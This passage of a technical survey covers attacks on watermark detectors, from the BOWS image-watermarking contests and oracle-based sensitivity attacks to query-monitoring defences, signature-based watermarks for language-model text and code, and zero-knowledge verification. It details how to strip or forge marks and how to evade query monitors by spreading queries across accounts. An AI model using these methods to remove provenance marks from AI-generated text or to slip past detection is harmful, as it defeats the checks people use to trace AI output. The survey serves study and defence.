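|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.00699 | 3,183 | 1× |
| 0.68 | 0.00693 | 1,204 | 2.6× |
| 0.8 | 0.00658 | about 412 | 7.7× |

This trade-off favours the designer. Going from the top row to the bottom one lowers the error exponent by 6%, which the designer can offset by marking 6% more coefficients. But the attacker's work grows only by a constant factor, as it did with the random band. With ten measurements per coefficient, the limit in the bottom row still allows a typical error of 0.016, compared with typical watermark values of 0.33.

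### Watching for suspicious queries

In *Are you threatening me?*, Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014) kept the detector's answers unchanged and added a second program that examines the queries. They called the combination a smart detector, and found that it needs only a few queries to recognise an attack. It can then ban the user or switch to a more complicated detection rule. Quiring and colleagues add the option of returning misleading answers.

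One of the two tests they proposed checks how close each item's score is to the threshold, because attackers have to submit many items with scores near it and honest users rarely do. In the toy scheme, an ordinary unmarked picture scores within 100 points of the threshold about one time in two million, and an undamaged marked picture even less often. Two such queries in a short period would be suspicious, although an honest user with a badly degraded copy of a marked picture could also trigger the alarm.

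The other test looks for line searches. To find the boundary, an attacker typically takes a marked picture and an unmarked one and submits mixtures of the two. The detector can easily recognise a mixture once it has both originals as well. If the mixture is half of each original, subtracting those halves leaves only rounding noise. With three unrelated pictures, the same subtraction leaves pixel values as large as those of a picture.

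Formally, the test is a likelihood ratio. The program finds the mixing proportions that make the observed queries most probable under an attack, then finds the best explanation that assumes independent honest queries. It raises an alarm if the attack explanation fits better by more than a set margin. Tondi and colleagues report simulations with just three queries of 20,000 samples each, in which the chance of missing the attack was about 10⁻⁵⁰ at a false alarm rate of about 10⁻²⁰. Those figures assume random signals that follow a bell curve and an attacker who doesn't know about the test.

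### Hiding among honest queries

An attacker who knows that the detector looks for line searches can mix ordinary pictures into the queries. The exact test then has to consider every subset of the queries. Tondi and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 892 years for a batch of 50, at a million calculations per second.

They therefore use a shortcut based on the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each query in the batch resembles every other. If all *N* queries are independent, no combination of them cancels out, but if some are mixtures of others, some combination nearly does. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which measures what is left, then drops to the level of rounding noise. Two related tests use the matrix's determinant. For batches of 80 short signals, all three tests ran in under two milliseconds.

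In a simulation with signals of 400 samples, these tests could detect three aligned queries hidden among 297 honest ones. An attacker who made only one useful query in a hundred would therefore risk being caught, and would need a million queries in total to make the toy attack's 10,000 useful ones. The closeness test needs more evidence when honest queries are mixed in. According to Tondi and colleagues, it is sure to work on long signals only if the number of attack queries grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the signal's length.

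Results on photographs were much weaker. Tondi and colleagues cut 1,338 images into small blocks and submitted batches of eight, four of them honest. They measured how well the smallest eigenvalue separated attacks from honest batches on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 0.69 (complete separation). The result was 0.15 for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 0.26 for blocks of 64 by 64. Even at 0.26, any cut-off would misjudge at least about 15% of batches, which is far above 10⁻⁵⁰. Detection should work better on full-sized pictures, as they chose small blocks partly to make the differences between the tests visible.

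The model of honest behaviour is also optimistic because it treats honest queries as independent of each other. A popular picture might reach a real service hundreds of times a day in slightly different versions, and these near-copies resemble the attacks that the tests are designed to detect.

An attacker can evade a monitor that examines each account separately by spreading the queries over many accounts, so that none has to submit two related pictures. Tondi and colleagues point out that their test works just as well on a pooled batch from many users, since mixing attack queries with other users' queries is mathematically the same as padding them with honest ones. But if the pool is too small, each batch contains too few attack queries to notice, and if it is too large, the attack may be over before the batch is full. Larger batches also make the test less accurate, and the covariance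 tests require the number of queries in a batch to be smaller than the number of samples in each query.

Suppose a service answers a million queries a day and checks them in batches of 300. An attacker who sends one query every 26 seconds, switching between accounts, puts about one in each batch and finishes 10,000 queries in three days. With batches of 5,000, sending one query per batch would take 50 days. The service would also have to keep its users' submissions long enough to compare them.

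None of this was available to the designers of DVD recorders. A sealed recorder could at most keep a record of its own queries, and a pirate could split the attack among several recorders that had no way to share those records.

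## Image watermarks tested by public contest and by yes-or-no queries

The operator of a website can count and limit queries, which the maker of a sealed recorder cannot do. On 15 December 2005 ECRYPT, a European research network in cryptology, put a watermark detector online and invited anyone to defeat it. The contest, Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), offered three watermarked greyscale pictures, each 512 by 512 pixels, of a strawberry, a woodland path and a church. Contestants uploaded altered versions, and about two seconds later the site showed whether the detector still found the mark and how close the altered picture was to the marked one. To enter the rankings, a contestant had to remove all three marks and keep each picture's PSNR above 30 decibels, which allows a typical change of about eight brightness levels out of 255. The organisers, Mauro Barni and Alessandro Piva, kept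 the algorithm secret for three months, then published it and ran the detector for another three months.

The contest at first allowed 30 uploads a day, according to the organisers' account in ECRYPT's *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge (2nd WaCha)* (2007), or 40, according to *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* by Westfeld (2006), a contestant from Dresden. Contestants were initially able to remove the watermark only from the strawberry picture. The organisers then raised the limit to 5,000 a day so that people could try sensitivity attacks. By mid-March contestants had uploaded 72,074 pictures, and ten of them had removed all three watermarks. Scott Craver's team at Binghamton University won with an average of 39.22 decibels, a typical change of 2.8 levels per pixel.

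In the second phase, Westfeld reached 58.07 decibels. That is a typical change of 0.3 brightness levels, about the same as the error from rounding a picture to whole levels. *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest* (Piva and Barni, 2007) calls the sensitivity attack the most successful of the contest.

### Noise, rotation and repair

Westfeld also measured how much ordinary processing the marks could survive. For each type of processing, he used the detector to find the mildest setting at which it no longer detected the mark.

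| Treatment | PSNR at which the mark disappeared |
|---|---|
| Greying out a strip along one edge | 14–23 dB |
| Random noise | 17–20 dB |
| Rotation by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees | 23–29 dB |
| Smoothing the edges between blocks | 32–36 dB |
| Sensitivity attack, about 100,000 queries per picture | 57–61 dB |

The marks were extremely robust to some kinds of damage. Westfeld darkened the strawberry image until only three shades of near-black remained, and the detector still found the mark. But rotating the image by one degree destroyed the mark, so an attacker who ignored the contest's quality rule could have removed it without querying the detector.

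That rule penalises rotation because PSNR compares pictures pixel by pixel. Westfeld shifted the picture of the woodland path one pixel to the right, which hardly anyone would notice, and the PSNR fell to 19.8 decibels. Another version, with obvious blotches in the sky, scored higher, at 30.8 decibels.

Contestants found other methods that made little use of the detector's answers. The embedder had left visible edges between blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and Westfeld met the 30-decibel quality limit by smoothing them. Bennour, Dugelay and Matta (2007), in *Watermarking attack*, exploited similarities between parts of the same picture. This was enough for one picture, but the other two needed further processing to stay within the quality limit. Comesaña and Pérez-González recount that another team found a previously published version of the church picture and used it to remove the mark at 37 decibels.

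### Learning from ruined pictures

Craver's team began by damaging the pictures as badly as they could without losing the mark, reasoning that the kinds of damage a mark survives reveal how it works. In *Estimation of Information Hiding Algorithms and Parameters*, Craver (2007) calls this excessive toughness "superrobustness" and considers it a security flaw.

In the most revealing test, the team added a different, extreme amount of brightness to each 8 by 8 block. Image quality fell to 3.94 decibels, but the detector still found the watermark. Adding the same amount to every pixel in a block changes only the block's average, not its finer frequency coefficients, so the watermark had to be in those coefficients. The team then erased whole frequency bands to find which ones didn't affect detection. That left 12 of the 64 coefficients in each block, or 49,152 per picture, a guess the published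 algorithm later confirmed.

To remove the mark, they amplified the largest of these coefficients until the detector returned no, then restored them one at a time wherever the result stayed no. In one picture, multiplying four coefficients by 3.55 was enough. The scheme hides a short message with an error-correcting code, and the detector returns yes only if it decodes exactly the right message. Craver had suspected that a few large spikes could cause a decoding error. The winning pictures had conspicuous damaged blocks, but a few bad blocks lower PSNR only slightly because it averages over all the pixels.

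The team made thousands of queries by hand. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007), Craver, Atakli and Yu later automated the search for extreme false positives. Their method applies to detectors that use normalised correlation, whose detection boundary is a cone. The attacker starts from a marked picture and repeatedly adds a small random pattern, keeping each one only if the answer is still yes. The accumulated noise, which they call a "noise snake", soon reaches the surface of the cone and grows outwards along it.

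Two snakes grown separately reveal how wide the cone is. Each has a part along the cone's axis and a part pointing away from it. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the snakes have little in common except the axis. If *X* and *Y* are the two snakes scaled to length 1, and *θ* is the angle between the cone's axis and its surface, then:

*X* · *Y* ≈ cos² *θ*

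The detector's threshold is cos *θ*. A threshold of 0.5, for example, gives a product of about 0.25.

On a detector with 500 features, growing both snakes took 1,016 queries on average. A second test, with noise of two different strengths, estimates the number of features. Together, the two numbers give the false positive rate, which for this detector was about 2 in 10³³, far too low to measure by submitting unmarked pictures. The method also supplies the threshold that El Choubassi and Moulin's attack requires the attacker to know already. The method doesn't scale especially well, because the queries needed to grow a useful snake increase roughly in proportion to the number of features. Craver and colleagues note that an expert working by hand could identify a common type of watermark with only dozens of queries.

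Craver advises designers to make detectors reject absurd inputs. If the mark contains an identifier, for instance, the detector could look up a stored copy of the marked picture and answer no to anything that doesn't resemble it. Limiting the size of the coefficients is less effective on its own, because an attacker can still destroy everything in the picture that the detector ignores.

### A hundred thousand queries per picture

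Westfeld's first sensitivity attack produced contradictory results. He brought a picture close to the decision boundary, then raised and lowered each of 4,096 coefficients in turn. For 308 of them, both changes made the mark disappear. This is impossible with a flat boundary, because if one change lowers the score, the opposite change raises it. Westfeld thought the message decoder was probably making the boundary irregular, much as a deliberately randomised detector would.

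He then looked for the fewest coefficients that could remove the mark. For the strawberry, three were enough if he changed each by about 600, which gave a PSNR of 42.6 decibels but left visible damage. He next tried to spread the change over more coefficients. For each candidate coefficient, he calculated on his own computer how far to change the enlarged set so that the PSNR would be at least as good as before, then queried the detector. If the detector no longer found the mark, he kept the candidate.

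After about 2,500 queries, he had found 30 useful coefficients and reached 49 decibels. After about 100,000 queries per picture, he had between 185 and 424 coefficients. About 95% of the pixels were then unchanged, and no pixel had changed by more than four levels.

Making 100,000 queries would have taken nine years at 30 uploads a day, but takes 20 days at 5,000 a day. Westfeld started on 24 March and had until mid-June. According to the organisers' logs, he used several internet addresses. He uploaded so much that the organisers cut the daily limit to 3,000.

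A strict daily query limit would have been less effective against attackers who accepted lower image quality. John Earl of Cambridge University, whose method Comesaña and Pérez-González describe, reached 35 to 38 decibels with slightly more than 1,500 queries by concentrating on changes that people are unlikely to notice. At 30 queries a day, that would take just over 50 days.

The contest was also meant to test whether knowing the algorithm helps an attacker. Excluding Westfeld's, the best result after the algorithm was published was 36.76 decibels, worse than Craver's result before publication. Westfeld thought he could have reached the same quality without the published paper. Barni and Piva concluded in the ECRYPT proceedings that knowing the algorithm makes an attack much faster but probably doesn't make the result much better. The comparison is rough because fewer people took part in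 the second phase and one of them dominated it.

### Finding the slope without the formula

Westfeld tailored his attack to this watermark. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which Comesaña, Luis Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González published in 2006, requires no knowledge of how the detector works. The attacker measures only how far the marked picture is from the boundary in different directions.

Suppose there are two samples, which the attacker lowers by *a* and *b*. The detector stops finding the mark once *a* + 2*b* reaches 10, but the attacker doesn't know this rule. They pick a direction, such as lowering both samples equally, and use repeated halving to find where the detector's answer changes. They then tilt the direction slightly towards one sample, find the boundary again and compare the distances.

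| Direction tried | Boundary point (*a*, *b*) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3.33, 3.33) | 22.2 |
| (1.1, 1) | (3.55, 3.23) | 23.0 |
| (1, 1.1) | (3.13, 3.44) | 21.6 |

Tilting towards the first sample makes the route longer, and towards the second makes it shorter. These differences give the local slope of the distance. For very small tilts, the two effects are equal and opposite, so the attacker should shift weight from the first sample to the second. A step of the right size turns the direction from (1, 1) to (1, 2), which meets the boundary at (2, 4). The squared distance there is 20, the smallest for any point on the boundary.

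For a picture, the attacker repeats the measurement for every pixel and then changes all the pixels at once according to the slope. If the new direction is worse, they try a smaller step. One round is enough if the boundary is flat, but a curved boundary may take more. The search is then sure to find the nearest point only if the boundary has no dents that could trap it. The name refers to Newton's method, which also uses the change in slope. On the contest pictures, Comesaña and Pérez-González used only the slope to save time.

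One round reached 56 to 58 decibels, nearly as good as Westfeld's result, without using any knowledge of the scheme. But a full round for 262,144 pixels takes 2.6 million queries at ten per boundary search, or more than a year at 5,000 queries a day. Measuring only 4,096 components of the slope, less than 2% of the total, still gave more than 40 decibels.

Comesaña and Pérez-González avoided the contest's query limit by building their own detector from code that the scheme's inventors had published. The code needed only a numerical key and a message length. They guessed that all three pictures contained the same message, and tried one key after another until all three decoded to the same text. After nine days on a shared computer, they found key 7168 and the message "BOWS*". With the key, they could also forge the mark. Limiting queries did not protect this watermark because the key was so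 short that attackers could find it from the pictures and the published code.

A reviewer copied the near-perfect pictures out of the paper's PDF and found that the detector picked up the watermark again. The authors confirmed this for two of the three pictures, and mild noise filtering made the mark detectable again in all three. An attack that stops right at the detection boundary leaves no margin for later processing, so to be safe an attacker has to go further and accept a lower PSNR.

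### Watermark detectors and image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns pictures to categories, such as the ten handwritten digits. An attacker may want to alter a 5 as little as possible so that the classifier reads it as an 8. Quiring and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

minimise *d*(*t*) subject to *f*(*x* + *t*) = *y*

*x* is the picture, *t* the change, *d*(*t*) the size of the change, *f* the classifier and *y* the answer the attacker wants. If *f* is a watermark detector and *y* is "unmarked", the same line describes watermark removal. An attack that needs only the final answer, such as the Blind Newton attack, therefore works on both classifiers and watermark detectors.

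Watermarking and machine learning researchers had mostly worked without noticing each other. The first group had concentrated on attackers who see only a yes-or-no answer, and the second on attackers with full access. Defences also carry over between the fields. Quiring and colleagues used a watermarking defence, watching for queries close to the decision boundary, to hinder attackers who were trying to copy a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, by querying it.

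The connection became more direct once neural networks began to embed and detect watermarks, because the detector was then an ordinary classifier. In 2023 Zhengyuan Jiang, Jinghuai Zhang and Neil Gong adapted HopSkipJump, an attack that fools classifiers using only their final answers, to remove neural watermarks from images. Their version starts from a heavily processed copy of the marked image that the detector no longer flags but that still resembles the original. It then works back towards the original along the detector's decision boundary.

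### Broken Arrows and the second contest

The second BOWS contest ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *break our watermarking system 2nd ed*. Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas designed a new watermark for the contest and described it in *Broken Arrows* (2008).

Broken Arrows splits a picture into wavelet coefficients, which record detail at different scales and positions, then uses a secret key to combine these into a much shorter list of numbers. The key also defines several cones in the space of such lists. The embedder picks the cone nearest to the picture and pushes the picture as deep inside it as the limit on distortion allows. The detector answers yes if the picture is inside any of the cones. Different pictures end up in different cones, which makes it harder to find the pattern by comparing them.

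Furon and Bas also took precautions against the attacks from the first contest. They made the shape of the cones irregular and partly random, and cut small notches, called "snake traps", into the surface to stop attackers from growing noise along it.

Quiring and colleagues describe three episodes, each of which gave attackers more information or access than the last. In the first, contestants had three pictures and could make 30 queries a day. In the second, the organisers lifted the daily limit. In the third, they published the algorithm and released 10,000 pictures marked with the same key. In 2009 Bas and Westfeld published two ways of estimating the key from those pictures. A provider who marks every picture with one key gives attackers the same kind of collection, even if nobody can query the detector.

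### Neural watermarks against Broken Arrows in 2026

In May 2026 Gesny and Giboulot compared this scheme with the neural watermarks VideoSeal and TrustMark. VideoSeal hides 256 bits and TrustMark 100, so they converted both into yes-or-no detectors. They tested 200 photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with every mark equally strong.

In the white-box test, the attacker had the complete neural detector and could calculate, over 250 steps, which pixel changes would lower its score fastest. This removed both neural marks at close to 60 decibels, a change about an eighth as large as the mark itself. Against Broken Arrows, the attacker had the secret key and a formula for the best possible attack, but removing every mark still took a change of about 40 decibels, slightly larger than the one that embedded it. The neural detectors have blind spots near almost every marked picture, which Gesny and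 Giboulot attribute to training on a limited set of examples. They also note that these detectors have no separate key, so anyone who obtains one can erase marks or copy them to other pictures.

For the black-box test, which allowed 2,000 queries per picture, they used CGBA, an attack other researchers had developed for image classifiers. To remove every Broken Arrows mark, CGBA had to change the pictures more than five times as much as for the neural marks, a gap of nearly 15 decibels. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because CGBA is designed for nearly flat boundaries like those of Broken Arrows. They found that the first unmarked picture CGBA reached was much further from the original for Broken Arrows than for VideoSeal, which slows the rest of the search. Even after they restricted the search to the lowest frequencies, it covered about 13,000 numbers per picture. Testing these one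 at a time would take far more than 2,000 queries, so CGBA removed the neural marks without enough queries to map the boundary.

The result for Broken Arrows depends on that budget. Westfeld's pictures were still improving long after 2,000 queries, and an attacker with 100,000 might get much closer to the 40 decibels that are possible with the key. Gesny and Giboulot also used a new key for every picture, so their test did not measure what an attacker could learn from many pictures with the same key, which is the method attackers used against this scheme in the second contest.

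When attackers had no access to the detector, the ranking was less clear. An attack that adjusts the picture to raise its score from a separate image-rating neural network was the most effective of these attacks on TrustMark, less effective on VideoSeal and ineffective against Broken Arrows. Another attack, which repeatedly compresses and rebuilds the picture with a neural network, damaged Broken Arrows most, because it removes the medium-scale detail that holds much of that mark. Against these attacks, Broken Arrows held up best as long as picture quality stayed above 35 decibels, and VideoSeal did better when the attacker could accept more distortion.

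Simpler methods that use no feedback, such as having an image generator redraw the picture, removed all three marks only at 30 decibels or less. Redrawing worked equally well on all three.

Measured by PSNR, access to a detector makes a large difference, since a change at 30 decibels is about 30 times as large as one at 60. But PSNR overstates the benefit for attackers who only need a convincing picture, because a redrawn photograph can look clean and still score badly, as Westfeld's one-pixel shift did. Gesny and Giboulot also left out rotation and cropping, which designers of modern watermarks usually handle with separate techniques. In the first BOWS contest, rotating the image by one degree was enough to remove the mark without querying the detector.

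## Verification without revealing the key: zero-knowledge proofs and public signatures

Anyone who has one of these detectors and its key can use them to erase or copy the mark. Cryptography offers two ways to let outsiders check a mark without giving them the secret key. The owner can run the detector privately and prove that the result is correct, or can build the mark from a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key.

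*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for letting outsiders verify a watermark. Someone who suspects that an AI wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send the summary to an AI company. And if a company is accused of generating harmful text, a court can't simply rely on that company to say whether the text carries its watermark. A proof of correct detection addresses the second problem, and a public signature addresses both.

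### Proving a score without showing the signs

Scott Craver proposed zero-knowledge watermark detection in 1999, and André Adelsbach and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi published protocols for correlation detectors in 2001. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and gives them no other information. In watermark detection, the statement is that a picture's detection score reaches the threshold.

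The owner first commits to the watermark. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that nobody else can read the number inside and the owner can't change it later. In one common design, the owner commits to a number *w* by choosing a random number *r* and publishing

*C* = *g*^*w* × *h*^*r*

where *g* and *h* are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from a power to its exponent. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, and raising a commitment to the power *y* gives a commitment to *y* times its number. A correlation detector such as the toy one needs only these two operations, so anyone can carry out its calculation on the sealed signs.

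The earlier four-sample example, with secret (+1, −1, +1, +1), content (12, 5, 9, 8) and threshold 20, shows how a protocol of this kind works.

1. The owner publishes commitments *C*₁ to *C*₄ to the four signs and proves that each contains either +1 or −1.
2. The owner and the verifier both calculate *C*₁^12 × *C*₂^5 × *C*₃^9 × *C*₄^8, which is a commitment to the score. Only the owner knows that the score is 24.
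3. Both divide the result by *g*^20, which leaves a commitment to the score minus the threshold, in this case 4.
4. The owner writes 4 as a five-digit binary number, 00100, commits to each digit and proves that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1. The verifier combines the five commitments with weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and checks that they give the commitment from step 3. The owner chooses the random numbers so that the two match.

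If the score were 16, the difference would be −4, which has no five-digit binary form, so the owner couldn't complete step 4. The 10,000-pixel toy picture needs 22 binary digits, because its score can't exceed 2.55 million. The commitments to its signs, at 32 bytes each, would take up 320 kilobytes.

The proofs in steps 1 and 4 build on a short exchange in which the owner shows that they know the numbers *w* and *r* inside a commitment *C*. The owner picks random numbers *u* and *v* and sends *A* = *g*^*u* × *h*^*v*. The verifier replies with a random number *e*. The owner returns *a* = *u* + *ew* and *b* = *v* + *er*, and the verifier checks that *g*^*a* × *h*^*b* equals *A* × *C*^*e*. Someone who didn't know *w* and *r* could prepare for one value of *e* at most. The verifier learns nothing about *w*, because *u* and *v* mask it. The verifier could have produced an equally convincing record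 alone, by picking *e*, *a* and *b* first and working out the *A* that fits. A longer version shows that *w* is one of two permitted values without showing which.

The owner has to publish the commitments before any dispute arises. Otherwise they could choose signs to suit somebody else's picture and then claim to find their mark in it. *PVMark* (2025) applies the same approach to language models, including Google's SynthID-Text watermark. It addresses the opposite kind of cheating, in which a provider denies having generated a harmful text by running the detector with the wrong key. Committing to the key at the start prevents this. The provider must then be able to prove a negative detector result as well as a positive one, which in the example means proving that 19 minus the score isn't negative.

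### A proven answer is still an answer

The protocol reveals only whether the score reached the threshold, but that is all the sensitivity attack requires. In the four-sample example, eight queries still reveal all four signs, as they did with a sealed detector. The owner could decline to prove negative results, but the attacker would treat each refusal as a negative result.

The protocol guarantees that an answer leaks at most one bit, however closely the attacker studies the proof. That is enough for a lawsuit in which the owner selects one picture and proves once that it carries the mark. If the owner runs a service that proves results about any picture people submit, the owner must also count the requests and eventually stop answering.

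RoSeMary, an earlier watermark for computer code, uses zero-knowledge proofs for verification. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) object that the yes-or-no result helps an attacker whether or not the key is hidden. Code is especially vulnerable because it offers few places to hide a mark. Their scheme records which model wrote a program through choices such as naming a variable num_val or NumVal, or writing *a* < *b* or *b* > *a*. A typical file has 10 to 30 places that an attacker could alter, so trying them one at a time takes a few dozen queries at most, compared with thousands for an image.

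Choi and colleagues would therefore have the provider run the detector and allow perhaps three queries per file. The service would also log queries and reject files that differ from earlier submissions by only a few characters. They acknowledge that these measures make attacks harder but give no cryptographic guarantee. An attacker would have to rewrite much of the file between queries, but a rewrite that large would probably remove the mark anyway, so the detector would be of little use. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 refactor 250 marked files, none kept its mark. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model that often left some variable names unchanged, preserved the mark in about a third.

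### Signing a text as the model writes it

A digital signature is a string of bits that the signer computes from a message using a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature for a new message without the secret key. In 2023, Fairoze and colleagues found a way to hide such a signature in the wording of generated text, so the detector contains no secret.

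The model first writes an opening block normally, which was 16 or 32 characters long in the experiments. The provider hashes this block, which turns it into a random-looking string of bits, and signs the hash. A second hash of the same block then scrambles the signature so that it looks random too. The model writes the rest of the passage in blocks of the same length, each carrying the next bit or two of the scrambled signature. To place a bit, the model writes a candidate block and hashes it. If the hash gives the wrong bit, the model discards the block and tries again. Placing one bit takes two attempts on average. With one bit per 16-character block, the 328-bit signature fills 5,248 characters, or about 1,000 tokens.

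To check a text, anyone can take the opening block, hash the blocks after it to recover the bits, unscramble them and test the signature with the public key. If they don't know where the passage begins, they can try every starting position.

Sometimes only one word can come next, such as "Rex" after "the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", whatever bit that word gives. The provider can add an error-correcting code, which lengthens the string to 360 bits and lets the detector tolerate two wrong bits. The repeated attempts don't seem to harm the writing. GPT-4 Turbo graded marked and unmarked texts similarly, with averages all between 27 and 40 out of 100, but the grades varied so much that they might not reveal a small loss of quality.

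### Hard to forge and easy to erase

A forger can run this detector a billion times on their own computer without learning anything that helps them sign a new opening. Fairoze and colleagues prove this by extracting the signature from any successful forgery. If the forged text doesn't contain an opening-length stretch of genuine text, that signature is for a message the provider never signed, so the forger must have broken the signature scheme.

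The signature covers only the opening block, so the proof does not protect the text after it. A forger could keep a genuine 16-character opening, recover its signature with the public detector and write a different continuation, redoing each block until it gives the right bit, as the provider does. The paper's definition does not count this as forgery, because the result shares its opening with a genuine text. A designer can require a longer overlap, so that a forger would have to copy more. *DHMark* (2026) describes another public-key watermark for text, in which a positive result is deliberately limited to showing that the text contains evidence authorised by the issuer. The document as a whole may have been altered.

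Changing a single word can erase the signature. A change in the opening block alters that block's hash, so the signature no longer matches. Changing a later word does almost as much damage, because each block's hash also covers all the earlier blocks of the passage. Every bit from the edit onwards has an even chance of being wrong, so an edit near the start makes about half of the 328 bits wrong, and the error-correcting code can repair only two. A signature can't be partly valid, unlike the toy watermark, which survives scattered damage because thousands of pixels each contribute a little evidence.

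The mark is certain to survive only if an unbroken run of about 2,000 tokens remains, because a run that long, twice the length of a signed passage, must contain one complete passage. Many texts are too short to hold even one. The generated answers in Milis and colleagues' experiments averaged 360 tokens. Fairoze and colleagues concede that the watermark is easy to remove and recommend the scheme for long texts from which nobody is trying to remove it. Later cryptographic watermarks use pseudorandom codes, which withstand scattered edits better.

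### A signature that survives compression

Images have room for a signature, but websites routinely compress and resize them. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) begins with a scheme that ignores these changes. The owner drops the last bit of every colour value, signs what remains and stores the signature in the last bits. No value changes by more than one level, so the picture keeps a PSNR of at least 48 decibels, and a forger would have to break the signature scheme. But even mild compression scrambles the last bits, which destroys the signature.

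Their second scheme replaces both fragile parts with neural networks. One network computes a fingerprint of the picture, a list of numbers that stays nearly the same when the picture is compressed or cropped. The owner signs the fingerprint, and a second network hides the fingerprint and signature in the picture as an ordinary robust watermark. The detector extracts both, checks the signature with the public key, and compares the extracted fingerprint with a fresh one computed from the picture. They prove that the mark survives any processing that leaves the fingerprint nearly unchanged and the watermark readable, and that a forger must either break the signature or find a different picture with a matching fingerprint.

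The second option is easy. Because the detector is public, the forger has the fingerprint network and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. Without querying any server, they can copy the signed fingerprint from any genuine picture, adjust a picture of their own until its fingerprint matches, and hide the copied data in it.

Fairoze and colleagues tested ten families of fingerprint networks on pairs of pictures, either an original and a heavily altered copy or two unrelated pictures. They scored each network by how often it rated a true copy as more similar than an unrelated picture, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best network in the SSCD family, which was designed to detect copies, scored 0.986. After 20 steps of an attack that could change each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, it scored 0.057, meaning it rated unrelated pictures as the better match almost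 every time. The attack lowered the similarity ratings of true copies and raised those of unrelated pictures, so the score combines two kinds of failure, and only the second is forgery. Fairoze and colleagues attacked only the fingerprint networks and didn't build the complete watermark.

Building it would also require a lot of hidden data. The shortest standard signature they consider has 384 bits, and the smallest SSCD fingerprint has 512 numbers, or 4,096 bits at eight bits each. TrustMark could carry at most about 200 bits, and ChunkySeal, the highest-capacity scheme that Gesny and Giboulot mention, carries 1,024. The picture could instead hold a reference to the full data in a database, but then nobody could check it while the database was offline. Fairoze and colleagues nonetheless expect capacity to improve and regard the weakness of the fingerprints as the main obstacle.

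They conclude that a robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable watermark is possible in theory, but that nobody can build some of its parts without a major advance in deep learning. The more accurate networks, especially the DINOv2 family, resisted the attack somewhat better, which is encouraging, but the correlation was weak and the attack was basic. Apple's experience supports their caution. In 2021 the company placed a fingerprinting network called NeuralHash on users' devices as part of a system for finding images of child abuse, and researchers soon showed how to make unrelated pictures match.

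### Publishing a substitute

An owner could also keep the real detector private and publish a less accurate one in its place. Chloé Imadache, Eva Giboulot and Teddy Furon examined such substitutes in *Evaluating the security of public surrogate watermark detectors* (2025). Gesny and Giboulot cite that study as evidence that neural detectors are brittle, and their own tests confirmed this.

Suppose the owner of the toy watermark publishes a list of signs that matches the secret list for 75% of the pixels. On pictures of 10,000 pixels, with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, a detector using this list misses about 3% of marked pictures. But an attacker can also use the list to defeat the private detector, without making any queries, by shifting each pixel by only 2.1 levels.

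Larger pictures make it safer for the owner to release a substitute detector. With a million pixels, a substitute that agrees with only 55% of the secret signs is as reliable as the full toy detector was on the small picture. If the private detector also allows one false positive in a million, an attacker guided by the substitute must shift each pixel by 19 levels to defeat the private detector, which visibly damages the picture. The substitute itself is still trivial to fool. Changing one pixel in ten by a single level makes it miss the watermark, and a similar change to an unmarked picture makes it report one. The public would then have a check that works only when nobody is cheating, while the owner kept a stronger one private. Releasing half of a key is based on similar reasoning.

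A substitute taken from a neural network is harder to assess, because nobody can count how many "signs" it shares with the original. Changes that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task, so an attack that defeats the public detector could also defeat the private one.

### Three separate kinds of protection

A watermarking scheme can keep its key secret, resist forgery or resist removal, but having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. *DHMark* distinguishes public detection from public verifiability for this reason. If the public detection rule also lets outsiders produce the mark, anyone can run the detector, but a positive result no longer shows who made the text.

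| Scheme | Does the key stay secret? | Is forgery hard? | Is removal hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge detection of the toy mark | In each proof, but not over 10,000 queries | Until the attacker learns the signs | Until the attacker learns some of the signs |
| Signature in a text | Yes | Yes, apart from reusing a signed opening | No |
| Signed fingerprint in an image | Yes | Not with current fingerprint networks | Outside the design |
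| Substitute toy detector, large picture | Mostly | Not for the public result | Only for the private result |

The most important property depends on what the person holding the content wants. A news agency that signs its photographs mainly needs protection against forgery, because honest readers have no reason to remove the signature. C2PA, an industry standard that attaches signed records to files, already provides this protection, although the record is easily lost when a file passes through a website. A student who submits a chatbot's essay wants the watermark gone, so a school needs one that is hard to remove. According to Fairoze and colleagues, no known scheme is hard to remove for an attacker who has the complete detector.

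## Cryptographic watermarks whose detector may be queried

Cryptographers faced a similar problem with encryption. The basic definition of security only requires a scheme to protect messages from an attacker who sees ciphertexts (encrypted messages), including ciphertexts of messages the attacker chose. But a server that decrypts incoming messages may reveal something by how it reacts, so stronger definitions also let the attacker request decryptions. A scheme can meet the basic definition and fail the stronger ones.

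For example, a sender can encrypt a message *m* by picking a random number *r* and sending *r* together with *m* ⊕ *F*(*r*). *F* is a secret function with random-looking outputs, and ⊕ flips each bit of *m* wherever *F*(*r*) has a one. Someone who only sees ciphertexts learns nothing about the messages. But an attacker who can request decryptions can flip the last bit of a ciphertext, submit the result and get back the original message with its last bit flipped. Queries made before the attacker receives the ciphertext don't help, because the attacker can't know which *r* the sender will pick. Cryptographers therefore distinguish attackers who can request decryptions only before they receive the target ciphertext from attackers who can continue afterwards.

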